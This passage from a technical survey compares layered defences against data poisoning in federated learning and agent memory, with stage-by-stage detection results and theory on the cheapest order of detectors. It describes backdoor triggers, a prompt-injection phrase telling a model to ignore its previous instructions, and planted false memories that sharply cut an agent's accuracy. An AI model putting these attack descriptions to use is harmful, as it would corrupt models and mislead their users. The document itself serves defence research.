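The server then has a list of values for each metric, one per client. MESAS assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, so it treats the median as a typical honest value. It splits the other values into those above and those below the median and computes each value's distance from the median. If all the clients are honest, the two sets of distances should be similar. MESAS compares their means with a t-test, their variances with Levene's test and their overall distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It also checks for single values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

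Suppose 11 honest clients send updates with lengths spaced evenly from 0.90 to 1.10, and nine malicious clients send updates of length 2.00. The median is 1.09. The ten values below it are 0.10 away on average, and the ten above it are 0.82 away. The t-test gives a probability of such a difference arising by chance that is far below 0.0001, the threshold MESAS uses when clients hold similar data.

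When a test is significant, MESAS divides that metric's values into two clusters and marks the clients in the smaller one as malicious. In the example, these are the nine clients with updates of length 2.00. After checking every metric, it removes all the marked clients and starts again with the rest. It stops when no test is significant, and the server averages the remaining models.

In each round, MESAS applies its metrics independently to the same clients and removes any client that at least one metric flags, so it applies the union rule repeatedly. Despite its name, it is not a cascade in which checks that need little compute come first and more demanding ones examine the clients that are left.

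The repetition matters because every metric acts as a dataset-level detector, so the median, the test results and the clusters depend on which clients are present. A client with a very extreme value can hide one with a moderately abnormal value, since splitting the values in two may separate only the extreme one. After the server removes the extreme client, the next pass may find the moderately abnormal one. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that this lets MESAS remove several kinds of poison in one run.

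### Results on nine attacks

In the main experiments, 20 clients, nine of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Six of the nine attacks were backdoors. Their triggers included a small square of pixels, a striped background behind cars (the "semantic" backdoor) and faint noise over the whole image. The "edge case" attack labelled one airline's aeroplanes as trucks, and another relabelled a whole class.

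The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for MESAS and three defences that rely mainly on one metric. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates to the last layer point in similar directions. Krum keeps only the model closest to its neighbours. Flame clusters models by the angles between them, then limits the size of the remaining updates and adds noise.

| Backdoor | No defence | FoolsGold | Krum | Flame | MESAS |
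|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel trigger | 42.9 | 1.9 | 83.5 | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| Clean-label | 38.9 | 1.9 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 3.7 |
| Semantic | 60.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Edge case | 6.6 | 2.6 | 20.9 | 18.9 | 2.6 |
| One class relabelled | 49.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Noise over the image | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

For the other three attacks, which were meant to make the model worse overall, Krauß and Dmitrienko report the percentage of clients that each defence classified correctly.

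| Untargeted attack | FoolsGold | Krum | Flame | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 55 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Reversing the sign of every parameter | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding noise to the parameters | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

A defence that accepted every client would score 55% in the second table, because 11 of the 20 clients are honest, so FoolsGold's result on random label flipping is no better than doing nothing. Krum always keeps one client and rejects the other 19, so its score of 50% means that the client it kept was honest.

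MESAS is the only one of the four that does well in every row, but FoolsGold is just as good against the backdoors. In these tests, MESAS beats FoolsGold only on random label flipping and added noise, and Flame also handles both perfectly. According to the coverage table, a two-stage pipeline of FoolsGold and Flame would therefore cover all nine attacks.

That pair might work badly, though the study tested each defence separately and so doesn't show how the pair would perform. Flame nearly doubled the pixel trigger's success rate, from 42.9% to 79.2%, close to the 83.0% that results from averaging only the poisoned models. It had evidently removed mostly honest clients. If FoolsGold then removed the malicious ones, few clients would be left. A stage can do harm against attacks it doesn't cover, so designers need to know what it removes in those cases as well as what it misses.

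MESAS also removed honest clients, but this reduced accuracy less. It discarded nine of the 11 honest clients in the clean-label test and five in the test with noise over the image. Clean accuracy was still 62.2% and 62.8%, respectively, compared with 63.6% when the server averaged only the honest models.

The attacks in the tables were fairly weak. Krauß and Dmitrienko count a backdoor as successful if it works more than 60% of the time, and none of the six did, even without a defence. They also ran stronger versions, including one in which each client had a random selection of classes in random proportions, which makes honest models differ from one another. That attack succeeded 77.4% of the time with no defence, at least 52.8% with each of the other defences, and 2.4% with MESAS.

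MESAS did not always give the lowest attack success. In a repeat of this test in the first round of federated training, attack success was 41.6% with MESAS and 23.0% with FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. The comparison is a little unfair to MESAS, since even averaging only the honest models gave 38.0%. In another test, with the smaller network SqueezeNet, attack success was 10.8% with MESAS and 10.3% with no defence.

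Another limitation is that the threshold for significance depends on the clients' data. The study used 0.0001 when clients held similar data, 0.001 when each client's data was unbalanced and 0.03 when the mix of classes varied freely between clients. Someone running a server that never sees the data may not know which to choose. The study also doesn't report results with individual metrics removed, so it's unclear whether all six are needed for these nine attacks. Krauß and Dmitrienko included some of them mainly to make evasion harder for attackers who know the defence.

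Using several metrics doesn't guarantee broad coverage. MultiMetrics, another 2023 defence, combines Euclidean, Manhattan and cosine distances. A later paper proposing a rival defence tested it on clients with uneven data, and a backdoor still succeeded 66% of the time on photographs of house numbers and 79% on CIFAR-10. This may be because all three metrics measure how far apart updates are, so an attack that looks normal on one may look normal on the others too.

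### A second layer for what the first one misses

Those tests come from the *FedDLAD* paper (Ding, Yang and Huang, IJCAI 2025), which presents a two-layer defence. The first layer, an ordinary detector, computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models and gives each client an outlier score based on how closely it connects to its nearest neighbours. The server then divides the clients into trusted and untrusted groups.

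The second layer examines individual parameters of the updates. For each parameter, it takes the values from all clients, finds the first and third quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, and treats a value as normal if it lies in the range

[Q₁ − μ(Q₃ − Q₁), Q₃ + μ(Q₃ − Q₁)]

where μ controls how wide the range is. It reverses the sign of any value outside the range. With quartiles of −0.1 and 0.3 and μ = 1.5, for instance, the range runs from −0.7 to 0.9, and a value of 2.0 becomes −2.0.

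A third component, Pardon, is meant to recover honest clients from the untrusted group. It averages the trusted updates, compares each untrusted update with this average, and readmits the most similar ones.

Ding and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the attack success rate as a percentage. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers.

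| Client data | Components | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | First layer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Similar | Both layers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Similar | Both layers and Pardon | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Uneven | First layer | 96.3 | 85.6 | 50.0 |
| Uneven | Both layers | 1.8 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Uneven | Both layers and Pardon | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

The first layer is enough when clients have similar data, and adding the second improves protection very little. When their data is uneven, honest clients' models differ so much that the first layer fails, and nearly all the protection comes from adding the second. Pardon has little consistent effect on the attack but raises clean accuracy by one to two percentage points on uneven data. Ding and colleagues did not test the second layer alone, so the first may be unnecessary when data is uneven.

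How flagged values were handled mattered as much as detecting them. When abnormal values were set to zero or replaced with the median, the attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time on CIFAR-10, and results on the other datasets were also poor. Reversing the sign of these values brought the attack success rate to an average of 2.4% over four datasets. A reversed value is as extreme as the original, so it moves the average away from the attacker's goal, whereas a zero only removes the original value's influence. Reversal may therefore help cancel poison that stayed within the normal range. It also distorts the contributions of honest clients with unusual data, although clean accuracy fell little in these tests.

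*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) also combines a detector with a second layer that limits the damage from undetected clients. Before comparing models, the detector converts each parameter into one of 45 symbols based on the band its value falls in. This step, called SAX, is meant to suppress small fluctuations and emphasise larger differences. The detector then clusters the clients by similarity. If it finds more than one cluster, it divides the clients into two groups and removes the smaller one.

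The second layer of FLAegis changes how the server combines the remaining models. For each parameter, it uses a Fourier transform to estimate how the clients' values are distributed and takes the most common value, because one extreme value can shift an ordinary average.

The experiment used six attacks on a classifier of handwritten characters with 50 clients. Min-max and min-sum move the poisoned update as far as possible while keeping it within the normal spread of updates. In the mimic attack, all malicious clients copy one honest client with unusual parameters, which gives that client's data far too much weight. LIE adds a small, carefully chosen amount of noise, and STATOPT pushes the model in the opposite direction from normal training. The table shows the final model's accuracy, in percent, with 40% of clients malicious. Accuracy was 84.5% with no attackers and no defence.

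| Attack | Full FLAegis | Without SAX | Without the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 82.5 | 77.5 | 83.9 |
| Min-sum | 83.3 | 78.4 | 84.1 |
| LIE | 83.8 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| STATOPT | 83.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Mimic | 81.5 | 83.3 | 59.2 |
| Label flipping | 83.9 | 83.1 | 84.9 |

The second layer is included almost entirely to handle the mimic attack, where it raises accuracy from 59.2% to 81.5%. In the other five rows, the detector classifies at least 97% of clients correctly, and the second layer lowers accuracy by about one point. The second layer is more useful when attackers are rarer. With 10% of clients malicious, the detector classified only 73% of clients correctly under min-max, and the second layer raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.3%. But it can't replace the detector, because when used alone, its accuracy fell to about 78% on min-max, min-sum and LIE as the share of malicious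 clients grew.

SAX adds about five points on min-max and min-sum but loses almost two on mimic, because the conversion to symbols makes the copied updates harder to separate from honest ones. Under the mimic attack, the detector identified every client correctly without SAX but only 82% with it. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might compare each version's worst result, which is 81.5% for the full system, 77.5% without SAX and 59.2% without the second layer. By that measure both components are worth keeping, even though each makes some results worse. Based on the coverage table, running the detector both with and without SAX might also help, but the team did not try this. It would probably reject more honest clients, and the existing detector already rejects about a fifth of them when there is no attack.

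Ding and colleagues tested only backdoors, and Mármol Campos and colleagues tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy. A second layer that limits every client's influence should depend less on the type of attack than a detector does, but neither study tested this on both kinds of attack.

A third design, *FLIFRA* by Anley, Genovese and colleagues, splits its layers between the clients and the server. Each client filters outliers from its own data before training, and the server gives more weight to clients whose past updates were close to the median. In tests on models that detect network attacks, with 40% of clients poisoned, adding the client-side filter to the server's weighting raised the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about three points on each of three datasets. A malicious client can skip the filter, so the gain depends on the attacker leaving that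 software alone, which is plausible if the attacker can only corrupt the data.

### What each stage contributes

The clearest stage-by-stage results come from a related problem, the poisoning of an AI agent's stored memory. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) studies an agent that stores notes from its conversations and retrieves them in later sessions. These notes aren't training data, so poisoning them doesn't change what the model has learned. But the system screens every new note with a four-stage pipeline under the union rule, much as a defender would screen a training set.

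The pipeline was built to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in text it reads. A direct injection addresses the model openly, for example by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. An indirect injection arrives in material the agent processes, such as tool output. Karunanidhi switched on the stages one after another and measured recall on 263 direct and 250 indirect injections, and the false positive rate on 339 harmless sentences that contain words typical of injections.

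| Stages in use | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (length and format) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + detector for passwords and personal data | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| + rules for injection phrases | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| + language-model classifier | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

Before the language-model classifier runs, all the recall on indirect injections comes from the second stage, which was designed to keep secrets out of the memory. It caught 155 of these injections because they contained strings that looked like passwords or keys. The injection rules caught no additional indirect injections, though their name suggests they would, but they supplied all of the 14.4% recall on direct injections. The second stage's success may also be fragile, since an indirect injection without such a string would get past it.

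Each stage's count in the table includes only the attacks that earlier stages missed, so it depends on the order of the stages. Karunanidhi also tested the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on its own, and it caught 93.2% of the indirect injections, missing 17 of 250. The language model would therefore also have caught at least 138 of the 155 injections that the secrets detector caught. If the language model examined every note, the secrets detector could add at most 17 catches, though it would still be useful as a much faster check.

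The language model alone also did better than the complete pipeline, with 75.7% recall on direct injections and the same 3.5% false positive rate. Under the union rule, adding stages cannot lower recall if the detector itself stays the same, so the language model must behave differently inside the pipeline. The pipeline normally calls it only for notes that come from untrusted sources, that other agents can read, or that the rules have flagged. The pipeline version may also use different instructions or a different threshold.

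The pipeline also had no defense against an attack in which Karunanidhi planted 360 short exchanges that stated false facts in ordinary language, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. The exchanges made up about 1.2% of the memory, and the pipeline rejected none of them. The agent's accuracy on questions about its past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. More stages of the same kind would probably not help, because a detector that checks only the text cannot distinguish a plain false statement from a true one.

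Catching it requires a different kind of information, such as where the note came from. The system already ranked notes from trusted sources somewhat higher during retrieval, but the default setting was too weak to matter, and accuracy was 32%. A stronger setting raised accuracy to 48%. But in a test with no poison, where the notes containing the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the stronger setting reduced accuracy from 86% to 4%.

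## What detectors cost and which order is cheapest

After choosing detectors that cover the expected attacks, a designer still has to decide what order to run them in. Under the union rule, fixed detectors remove the same items in any order, so the designer can pick the order that costs least, whether in computing time, money or an inspector's hours. Reordering dataset-level detectors can change what they catch, so the designer has to consider that as well as cost.

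### Measured running times

In tests on an ordinary processor, Karunanidhi found that the rule-based stages of the agent-memory pipeline screened a text in tens of microseconds. Detectors built on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, took about 200 milliseconds. The rules were several thousand times faster, though a graphics processor would narrow the gap.

The slower detectors weren't always better. Two of the three transformers caught 41% of direct injections, compared with 14% for the rules, but they also flagged 43% of the harmless sentences that contain words typical of injections. The third caught 23% of direct injections but no indirect ones, while the rule-based stages caught 62% of the indirect ones.

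Screening with a large language model usually takes one call per item. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect on three AI research assistants. Screening every page the assistants retrieve would add 5.9 to 28.4 calls per question and raise the cost by 33% to 61%. Screening only user-generated pages, such as Reddit threads, would add 1.4 to 5.3 calls and raise the cost by 7% to 11%. These percentages are based on the number of calls and ignore differences in their length.

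In 2023, Krauß and Dmitrienko timed a range of federated learning defences on one server, with 20 clients training an image classifier of about 11 million parameters. Averaging the clients' models with no defence took 0.12 seconds.

| Defence | Time per round |
|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 0.14 seconds |
| Krum | 6.02 seconds |
| Flame | 7.92 seconds |
| MESAS | 24.37 seconds |
| FLTrust | 25.12 seconds |
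| Auror | 12 hours |

FoolsGold is fast because it looks at only one layer of each model, while Auror takes 12 hours per round because it runs a huge number of clustering steps. Over 100 rounds of training, MESAS would add about 41 minutes and Auror 50 days. Krauß and Dmitrienko left Auror out of their detection tests because it was so slow, so their results don't show whether it detects anything the others miss.

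### Costs per item and fixed costs

Only some of the resources a detector uses grow with the number of items it examines. FLTrust trains its own model on the server in every round, which takes the same time whether there are ten clients or a thousand. If a detector uses a fixed amount F plus an amount c for each item, examining N items takes F + cN. A fixed amount of 10,000 units comes to 0.01 units per item in a dataset of a million items, but 10 units per item in a dataset of 1,000.

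A detector's fixed cost is the same at every position in the pipeline, so it affects whether to include the detector but not where to put it. The calculation of the cheapest order should therefore use only c.

However, training time can depend on how much data earlier stages remove. BaDLoss has to train on the suspect data before it can score any example, and the length of each epoch depends on how many examples are left. If an earlier stage removes a tenth of the data, this training takes about a tenth less time. The savings are larger for detectors that compare every pair of items. Halving the number of clients from 20 to 10 reduces the number of pairs from 190 to 45, which removes about three quarters of the work. The standard theory omits these effects and treats each stage's compute per item as constant.

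### The ordering rule

Number the stages in the order in which they run. Stage i costs cᵢ for each item it examines and has pass probability pᵢ, and a flagged item skips all later stages. Every item reaches stage 1, a share p₁ reaches stage 2, and a share p₁p₂ reaches stage 3. The expected cost per item is therefore

E[C] = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + … + p₁p₂⋯pₙ₋₁cₙ

Multiplying the pass probabilities like this assumes that the stages flag items independently of one another. On that assumption, the cheapest order sorts the stages by

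c / (1 − p)

from smallest to largest. Since 1 − p is the probability that the stage flags an item, the ratio is the average cost of finding one item to remove.

Suppose stage A costs 1 unit per item and flags 1% of items, while stage B costs 5 units and flags 50%. The ratio of cost to fraction flagged is 1/0.01 = 100 for A and 5/0.5 = 10 for B, so B should go first. Only unflagged items reach the second stage, so running B first costs 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 units per item. Running A first costs 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 units, about 8% more, even though A is the cheaper detector.

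The proof works by swapping neighbours. Take any order in which A and B stand next to each other. Swapping them has no effect on the stages before them. It has no effect on the stages after them either, because the share of items that passes both is p_A × p_B in either order. Only the cost of the pair itself can change. For each item that reaches the pair, this cost is

A first: c_A + p_A c_B

B first: c_B + p_B c_A

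Running A first is at least as cheap if c_A + p_A c_B ≤ c_B + p_B c_A. Collecting the terms in c_A and c_B gives c_A(1 − p_B) ≤ c_B(1 − p_A), and dividing by both flagging probabilities gives

c_A / (1 − p_A) ≤ c_B / (1 − p_B)

If an order isn't sorted by this ratio, some stage comes just before one with a smaller ratio. Swapping the two lowers the cost. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the sorted order, so no other order can be cheaper.

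A defender can use the rule without labelled poison because the rule depends only on how many items each detector flags, rightly or wrongly. The defender can estimate that number by running the detectors on a random sample of the data.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is much older than research on data poisoning. In the review *Sequential testing problem*, Ünlüyurt (2025) credits it to a 1972 paper by Butterworth on finding faults in machines. The simplest kind of machine works only if all its parts work, so a tester can stop at the first broken part. A pipeline under the union rule has the same structure, so it can stop at the first detector that raises a flag.

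Database engineers face the same problem when a query has several conditions and they want to discard non-matching records with as little computation as possible. They sort the conditions by (s − 1)/c, where s is the share of records that meet the condition, and get the same order. *Algorithms for distributional and adversarial pipelined filter ordering problems* lists other names for the problem, including "learning with attribute costs" and "satisficing search".

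The most recent restatement, *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026), is intended for search rankings, spam filters and fraud detection. It gives the exchange proof and relates the result to a scheduling rule Smith published in 1956, which sorts jobs on a machine by their length divided by their importance. Importance in Smith's rule corresponds to the flagging probability.

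In 500 simulated runs, each with a million items and 50 filters, every filter had a cost c drawn at random from 1 to 100 and a pass probability p from 0.4 to 1. Sorting by c/(1 − p) was cheapest in every run. Starting with the cheapest filter always cost more, but the results were fairly stable. Starting with the filter that removes the most items was sometimes extremely expensive.

The simulated filters satisfied the proof's assumptions, so this result was guaranteed. The filters also removed far more than a poison detector normally would. The average filter flagged 30% of items, so an average of about 3% of items were left after ten filters in random order. If each filter flagged 2%, about 82% would be left.

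Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover*, note that running n tests from cheapest to most expensive never costs more than n times the minimum, even if the tests aren't independent. Sorting by the share of items each test removes has no such limit. Suppose one filter costs 1 unit per item and flags 99.0% of items, and another costs 1,000 units and flags 99.1%. Sorting by share removed runs the second filter first and costs about 1,000 units per item, while the reverse order costs 11.

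### When poison is rare

A hypothetical dataset has a million items, 1% of them poisoned. Detector A costs 1 unit per item and catches 60% of the poisoned items, while detector B costs 100 units per item and catches 90%. Both flag 1% of clean items.

A flags 6,000 poisoned items and 9,900 clean ones, which is 1.59% of the total. B flags 9,000 and 9,900, which is 1.89%. The ratio c/(1 − p) is far lower for A (about 63) than for B (about 5,300), so A should go first. Running A first leaves 984,100 items for B and takes 1 million + 98.4 million = 99.4 million units. Running B first takes 100 million + 1.0 million = 101.0 million. The best order saves only 1.6%, even though B takes a hundred times as many units per item as A.

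The saving is small because most items pass both detectors, and an item that passes both takes 101 units in either order. Most of the saving also comes from A's false alarms, since 9,900 of the 15,900 items that A stops before they reach B are clean.

The next table repeats the calculation for other poison rates, with costs in millions of units.

| Poison rate | Flagged by A | Cost with A first | Cost with B first | Saving |
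|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.06% | 99.9 | 101.0 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.59% | 99.4 | 101.0 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 6.90% | 94.1 | 100.9 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 30.50% | 70.5 | 100.5 | 29.9% |

Let s be the share of items that pass every stage, and let T be the cost of running all the stages on one item. For any number of detectors, every order costs between sT and T per item on average, because the items that pass every stage incur the full cost and no item incurs more. The most expensive order therefore costs at most 1/s times as much as the cheapest. If 97% of items pass every stage, it costs at most 3.1% more. These limits hold even if the detectors aren't independent.

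Karunanidhi reports that, while loading 124,462 real chat exchanges into the memory and before adding any poison, the pipeline refused 109 of them because they seemed to contain passwords. If the rules take 50 microseconds per exchange and a transformer takes 200 milliseconds, running the transformer on every exchange would take about 6.9 hours. Running the rules first would add about 6 seconds, but the transformer could then skip the 109 refused exchanges, which would save about 22 seconds. The rules should go first, though this order saves only about 16 seconds overall.

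Adding a cheap early stage can still lower the total cost. In the example with a million items, running B alone would cost 100 million units, and putting A before it lowers that by 0.6%. An early stage reduces the total whenever its ratio c/(1 − p) is below the cost per item of everything after it. For A, the ratio is 63 and the later cost is 100.

When poison is rare, the rule also favours inaccurate detectors. Suppose two detectors each cost 100 units and catch 90% of the poison, but one flags 5% of clean items and the other 0.1%. With 1% poison, the first flags about 5.9% of all items and the second 1.0%, so the rule puts the first one earlier. This is harmless for ordering detectors that the pipeline will use anyway, since the union rule removes the same items in any order, but it would be a bad way to choose which detectors to use.

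Changing the order of detectors could save more in federated learning, where experiments often make nearly half the clients malicious. But most detectors there are dataset-level, so changing the order might also change which clients they remove. For large datasets with little poison, later stages must also skip most of the clean items to save much, and early clearing lets them do this.

### Overlapping detectors

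Detectors are rarely independent. Two that look for similar traces will flag many of the same items, and flagging an item that an earlier stage has already removed saves no further work. The work a stage saves therefore depends on the share it flags among the items that all earlier stages let through. To account for this, the cost formula uses the actual share of items that reaches each stage instead of the product of pass probabilities.

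Suppose three detectors each cost 1 unit per item, and each passes only unflagged items to the next. On the full dataset of 10,000 items, A would flag 400, B would flag 300 (including 290 that A also flags), and C would flag 200 that neither A nor B flags. Sorting by c/(1 − p) gives the order A, B, C, which costs 10,000 + 9,600 + 9,590 = 29,190 units. But after A has run, B flags only 10 more items while C flags 200, so running C before B lowers the total to 10,000 + 9,600 + 9,400 = 29,000 units.

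This suggests a greedy method in which the designer picks, at each step, the detector that flags the most remaining items per unit of cost. Munagala, Babu and colleagues (2005) analysed this method for database queries in *The pipelined set cover problem*. They showed that finding the best order is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The greedy order never costs more than four times the minimum, as *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020) confirms. *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020) extends the guarantee to a broader class of scheduling problems.

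The greedy method can miss the cheapest order. Suppose that, of 1,000 items, detector Y flags five, detector Z flags five others, and detector X flags six, three of them Y's and three of them Z's. Each detector costs 1 unit per item it checks. The greedy method starts with X, and the order X, Y, Z costs 1,000 + 994 + 992 = 2,986 units, while Y, Z, X costs 1,000 + 995 + 990 = 2,985. Dropping X saves much more, reducing the cost to 1,995 units without missing any flagged items, because Y and Z together flag everything X does.

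A factor of four is also the best guarantee an efficient method can give when detectors may overlap in any way, according to Ghuge, Moondra and Singh (2026) in *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations*. They improve the factor to two for tests of equal cost that satisfy a strong form of negative dependence, in which a flag from one test makes flags from the others less likely. Detectors for different attack families might come close to meeting this condition on poisoned items, but perhaps not on clean ones, because an unusual clean item could set off several detectors at once.

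These results have limited importance for poison detection. If 97% of items pass every stage, the worst order costs at most 3.1% more than the best, a much tighter bound than a factor of four. Pipelines are also short. Five detectors have only 120 possible orders, so a designer can run all five on a random sample, record which items each one flags, and calculate the cost of every order. This gives the cheapest order for the sample without assuming independence. For longer pipelines, Deshpande and colleagues mention earlier algorithms that use such a sample to find an order costing at most four times the sample's minimum.

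### Uncertain flagging rates

An estimate of a detector's flag rate can be rough when the detector flags few items in the sample. If it flags ten items in a sample of 1,000, the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The rate may also change when new data arrives or an attack begins.

*Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (Alyoubi, Helmer and Wood, 2015) deals with this by giving each database filter a range of pass probabilities. An order's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best order for the true probabilities. The minmax-regret rule picks the order whose largest possible regret is smallest. Finding an order's largest regret only requires checking the cases where each probability is at either the top or the bottom of its range.

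In one example, three filters each cost 1 unit per item. Filter 1 passes between 20% and 80% of items, filter 2 between 30% and 50%, and filter 3 between 10% and 40%.

| Order | Largest regret per item |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.05 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.75 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.43 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.30 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.32 |

The rule gives the order 3, 1, 2. Its worst case occurs when filter 3 passes 40%, filter 1 passes 80% and filter 2 passes 30%. This order takes 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.72 units, while the best order, 2, 3, 1, would take 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.42. Sorting by the midpoints of the ranges gives 3, 2, 1, which is almost as good here, but with many filters the regret from using midpoints can grow without limit.

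Alyoubi and colleagues also proved a version of this problem NP-hard, so they developed a shortcut that adds filters one at a time, placing each where the largest regret is smallest. It checks only cases in which the filters up to some point in the order pass as many items as they can and the rest pass as few as they can. On searches of a large email collection with up to ten filters, the shortcut found the best order 84% of the time, and its largest regret was never more than 5% above the minimum. Sorting by midpoints gave a largest regret up to 49% above the minimum. In a separate database test, a query took 135 seconds with an order based on average values and 60 seconds with the best order.

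The order usually matters less for poison detectors. Suppose A costs 1 unit per item and flags a share f_A between 0.5% and 5%, while B costs 2 units and flags a share f_B between 1% and 4%. Running B first then costs 2f_A − f_B more per item than running A first. If A flags 0.5% and B flags 4%, running A first wastes 0.03 units per item. If A flags 5% and B flags 1%, running B first wastes 0.09. The minmax-regret rule therefore puts A first, which wastes at most about 1% of a total cost of roughly 3 units.

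Even that may be too pessimistic. Alyoubi and colleagues let each filter's rate vary separately, but a rise in the poison rate would usually make several detectors flag more items at once. That makes the extreme case, where one detector flags as little as possible and another as much as possible, less likely.

If rates drift while data keeps arriving, the defender can update the order of detectors instead of fixing it in advance. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) presents a version of the greedy method that does this for continuous streams of records. This version might suit an agent's memory or a regularly updated document collection.

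A more cautious approach assumes that an opponent chooses which filter will catch each item. *The expanding search ratio of a graph* (2016) describes this version and measures waste as the total cost of the filters run up to and including the one that catches the item, divided by the cost of that last filter. If three filters of equal cost run in a fixed order, the opponent can make sure only the last one catches the item, so the defender spends three times as much as necessary. Shuffling the filters for each item lowers the average to twice as much. Clean items still go through all three filters, so shuffling matters only if an attacker sends a large amount of poison through the pipeline.

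### Shared work and voting

Some stages depend on others. A neighbour check can't run until an encoder has turned each item into a vector, and the encoder flags nothing itself. Suppose the encoder takes 10 units of compute, the neighbour check takes 1 and flags 5% of items, and a perplexity filter takes 3 and flags 2%. The ratio of compute to fraction flagged is 11/0.05 = 220 for the encoder and neighbour check together and 3/0.02 = 150 for the perplexity filter, so the perplexity filter should go first. Leaving out the encoder would give the neighbour check a ratio of 20 and wrongly put it first.

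Ünlüyurt reports that an efficient method from 1973 finds the cheapest order if each stage directly depends on at most one other. This covers the common case where several detectors share an encoder. With more complicated dependencies, finding the cheapest order becomes NP-complete.

Stages can also share overhead, such as the delay in contacting a remote language model. Suppose each contact takes 10 units of time and each of two checks takes 1. Requesting both checks together takes 12 units. Requesting them separately takes 11 for the first and another 11 if the item passes, which averages 21.9 units per item if 99% of items pass. Separate requests are faster only if the first check flags more than about 91% of items, which no practical poison detector would do. When poison is rare, combining requests can therefore save far more time than reordering them.

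Some defenders may prefer to remove an item only if at least two of three detectors flag it. The first two detectors decide the outcome when they agree, so the third runs only on items where they disagree. If each detector costs 1 unit per item and independently flags 2% of items, the average cost is 2.04 units per item, compared with 2.94 under the union rule, which removes an item if any detector flags it.

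With voting, the best order depends on the results so far. After one flag, a second would remove the item, so the next detector should have the lowest cost per flag, c/(1 − p). After one pass, a second would keep the item, so the next detector should have the lowest cost per pass, c/p. Under the union rule, the order can be fixed in advance, because an item continues only if every result so far has been a pass.

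More elaborate rules are harder to optimise. In *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation*, Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen (2026) allow any logical combination of test results and any dependence between tests. They prove that finding the minimum cost is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is probably much harder than the usual NP-hard problems. They also give an algorithm that solves small cases exactly.

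In one of their examples, three tests cost 1 unit each and a fourth costs 10, and each test has two equally likely results. Running the expensive test before rather than after one of the cheap ones raises the expected cost from 4.5 to 6.75 units. Order matters much more here than in the poisoning examples because each result has an even chance of making the expensive test unnecessary.

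## Clearing clean data early and escalating the rest

When poison is rare, a pipeline can save far more by clearing most items after a cheap stage than by reordering its detectors.

### What early clearing saves and risks

A pipeline again screens a million items, 1% of them poisoned, with one detector that uses 1 unit of compute per item and another that uses 100. Under the union rule, the best order uses about 99 million units. If the 1-unit detector instead clears 90% of the items, the 100-unit detector examines only 100,000, and the total falls to 1 million + 10 million = 11 million units.

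In general, if the first stage costs c₁ per item and escalates a share e of the items to a second stage that costs c₂, the average cost per item is

c₁ + e·c₂

This is less than running the second stage on everything would take whenever c₁ is below (1 − e)c₂. In the example, c₁ is 1 unit and (1 − e)c₂ is 90, so even a much slower first stage would be worth having.

Clearing data early makes the pipeline miss more poison. If the first detector clears 5% of the 10,000 poisoned items, those 500 items enter the training set however good the second detector is. If the second detector catches 90% of the poison it examines, the pipeline's recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, so clearing even a small share of the poison could let an attack succeed.

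Clearing also needs a different threshold from removal. Suppose the low-compute detector, set to a low threshold, flags 99% of the poison and 10% of the clean items. Deleting everything it flags would remove 99,000 clean items, which is too many, but the same threshold works well for clearing. The detector clears only 100 poisoned items and escalates 108,900 items in total, which brings the total compute to 11.9 million units.

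A detector's blind spots matter more here than under the union rule, where another stage can catch what one misses. If a defender cleared every image whose label agreed with its neighbours' labels, nearly all clean-label poison would skip the later stage designed to catch it. A clearing stage therefore has to detect every attack family the defender cares about. The defender could clear only the items that several lightweight detectors all accept. If three detectors, each using 1 unit of compute per item, together cleared 80% of the items, the total would be 3 million + 20 million = 23 million units, less than a quarter of the compute needed to run the most demanding detector on everything.

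### Origins in face detection

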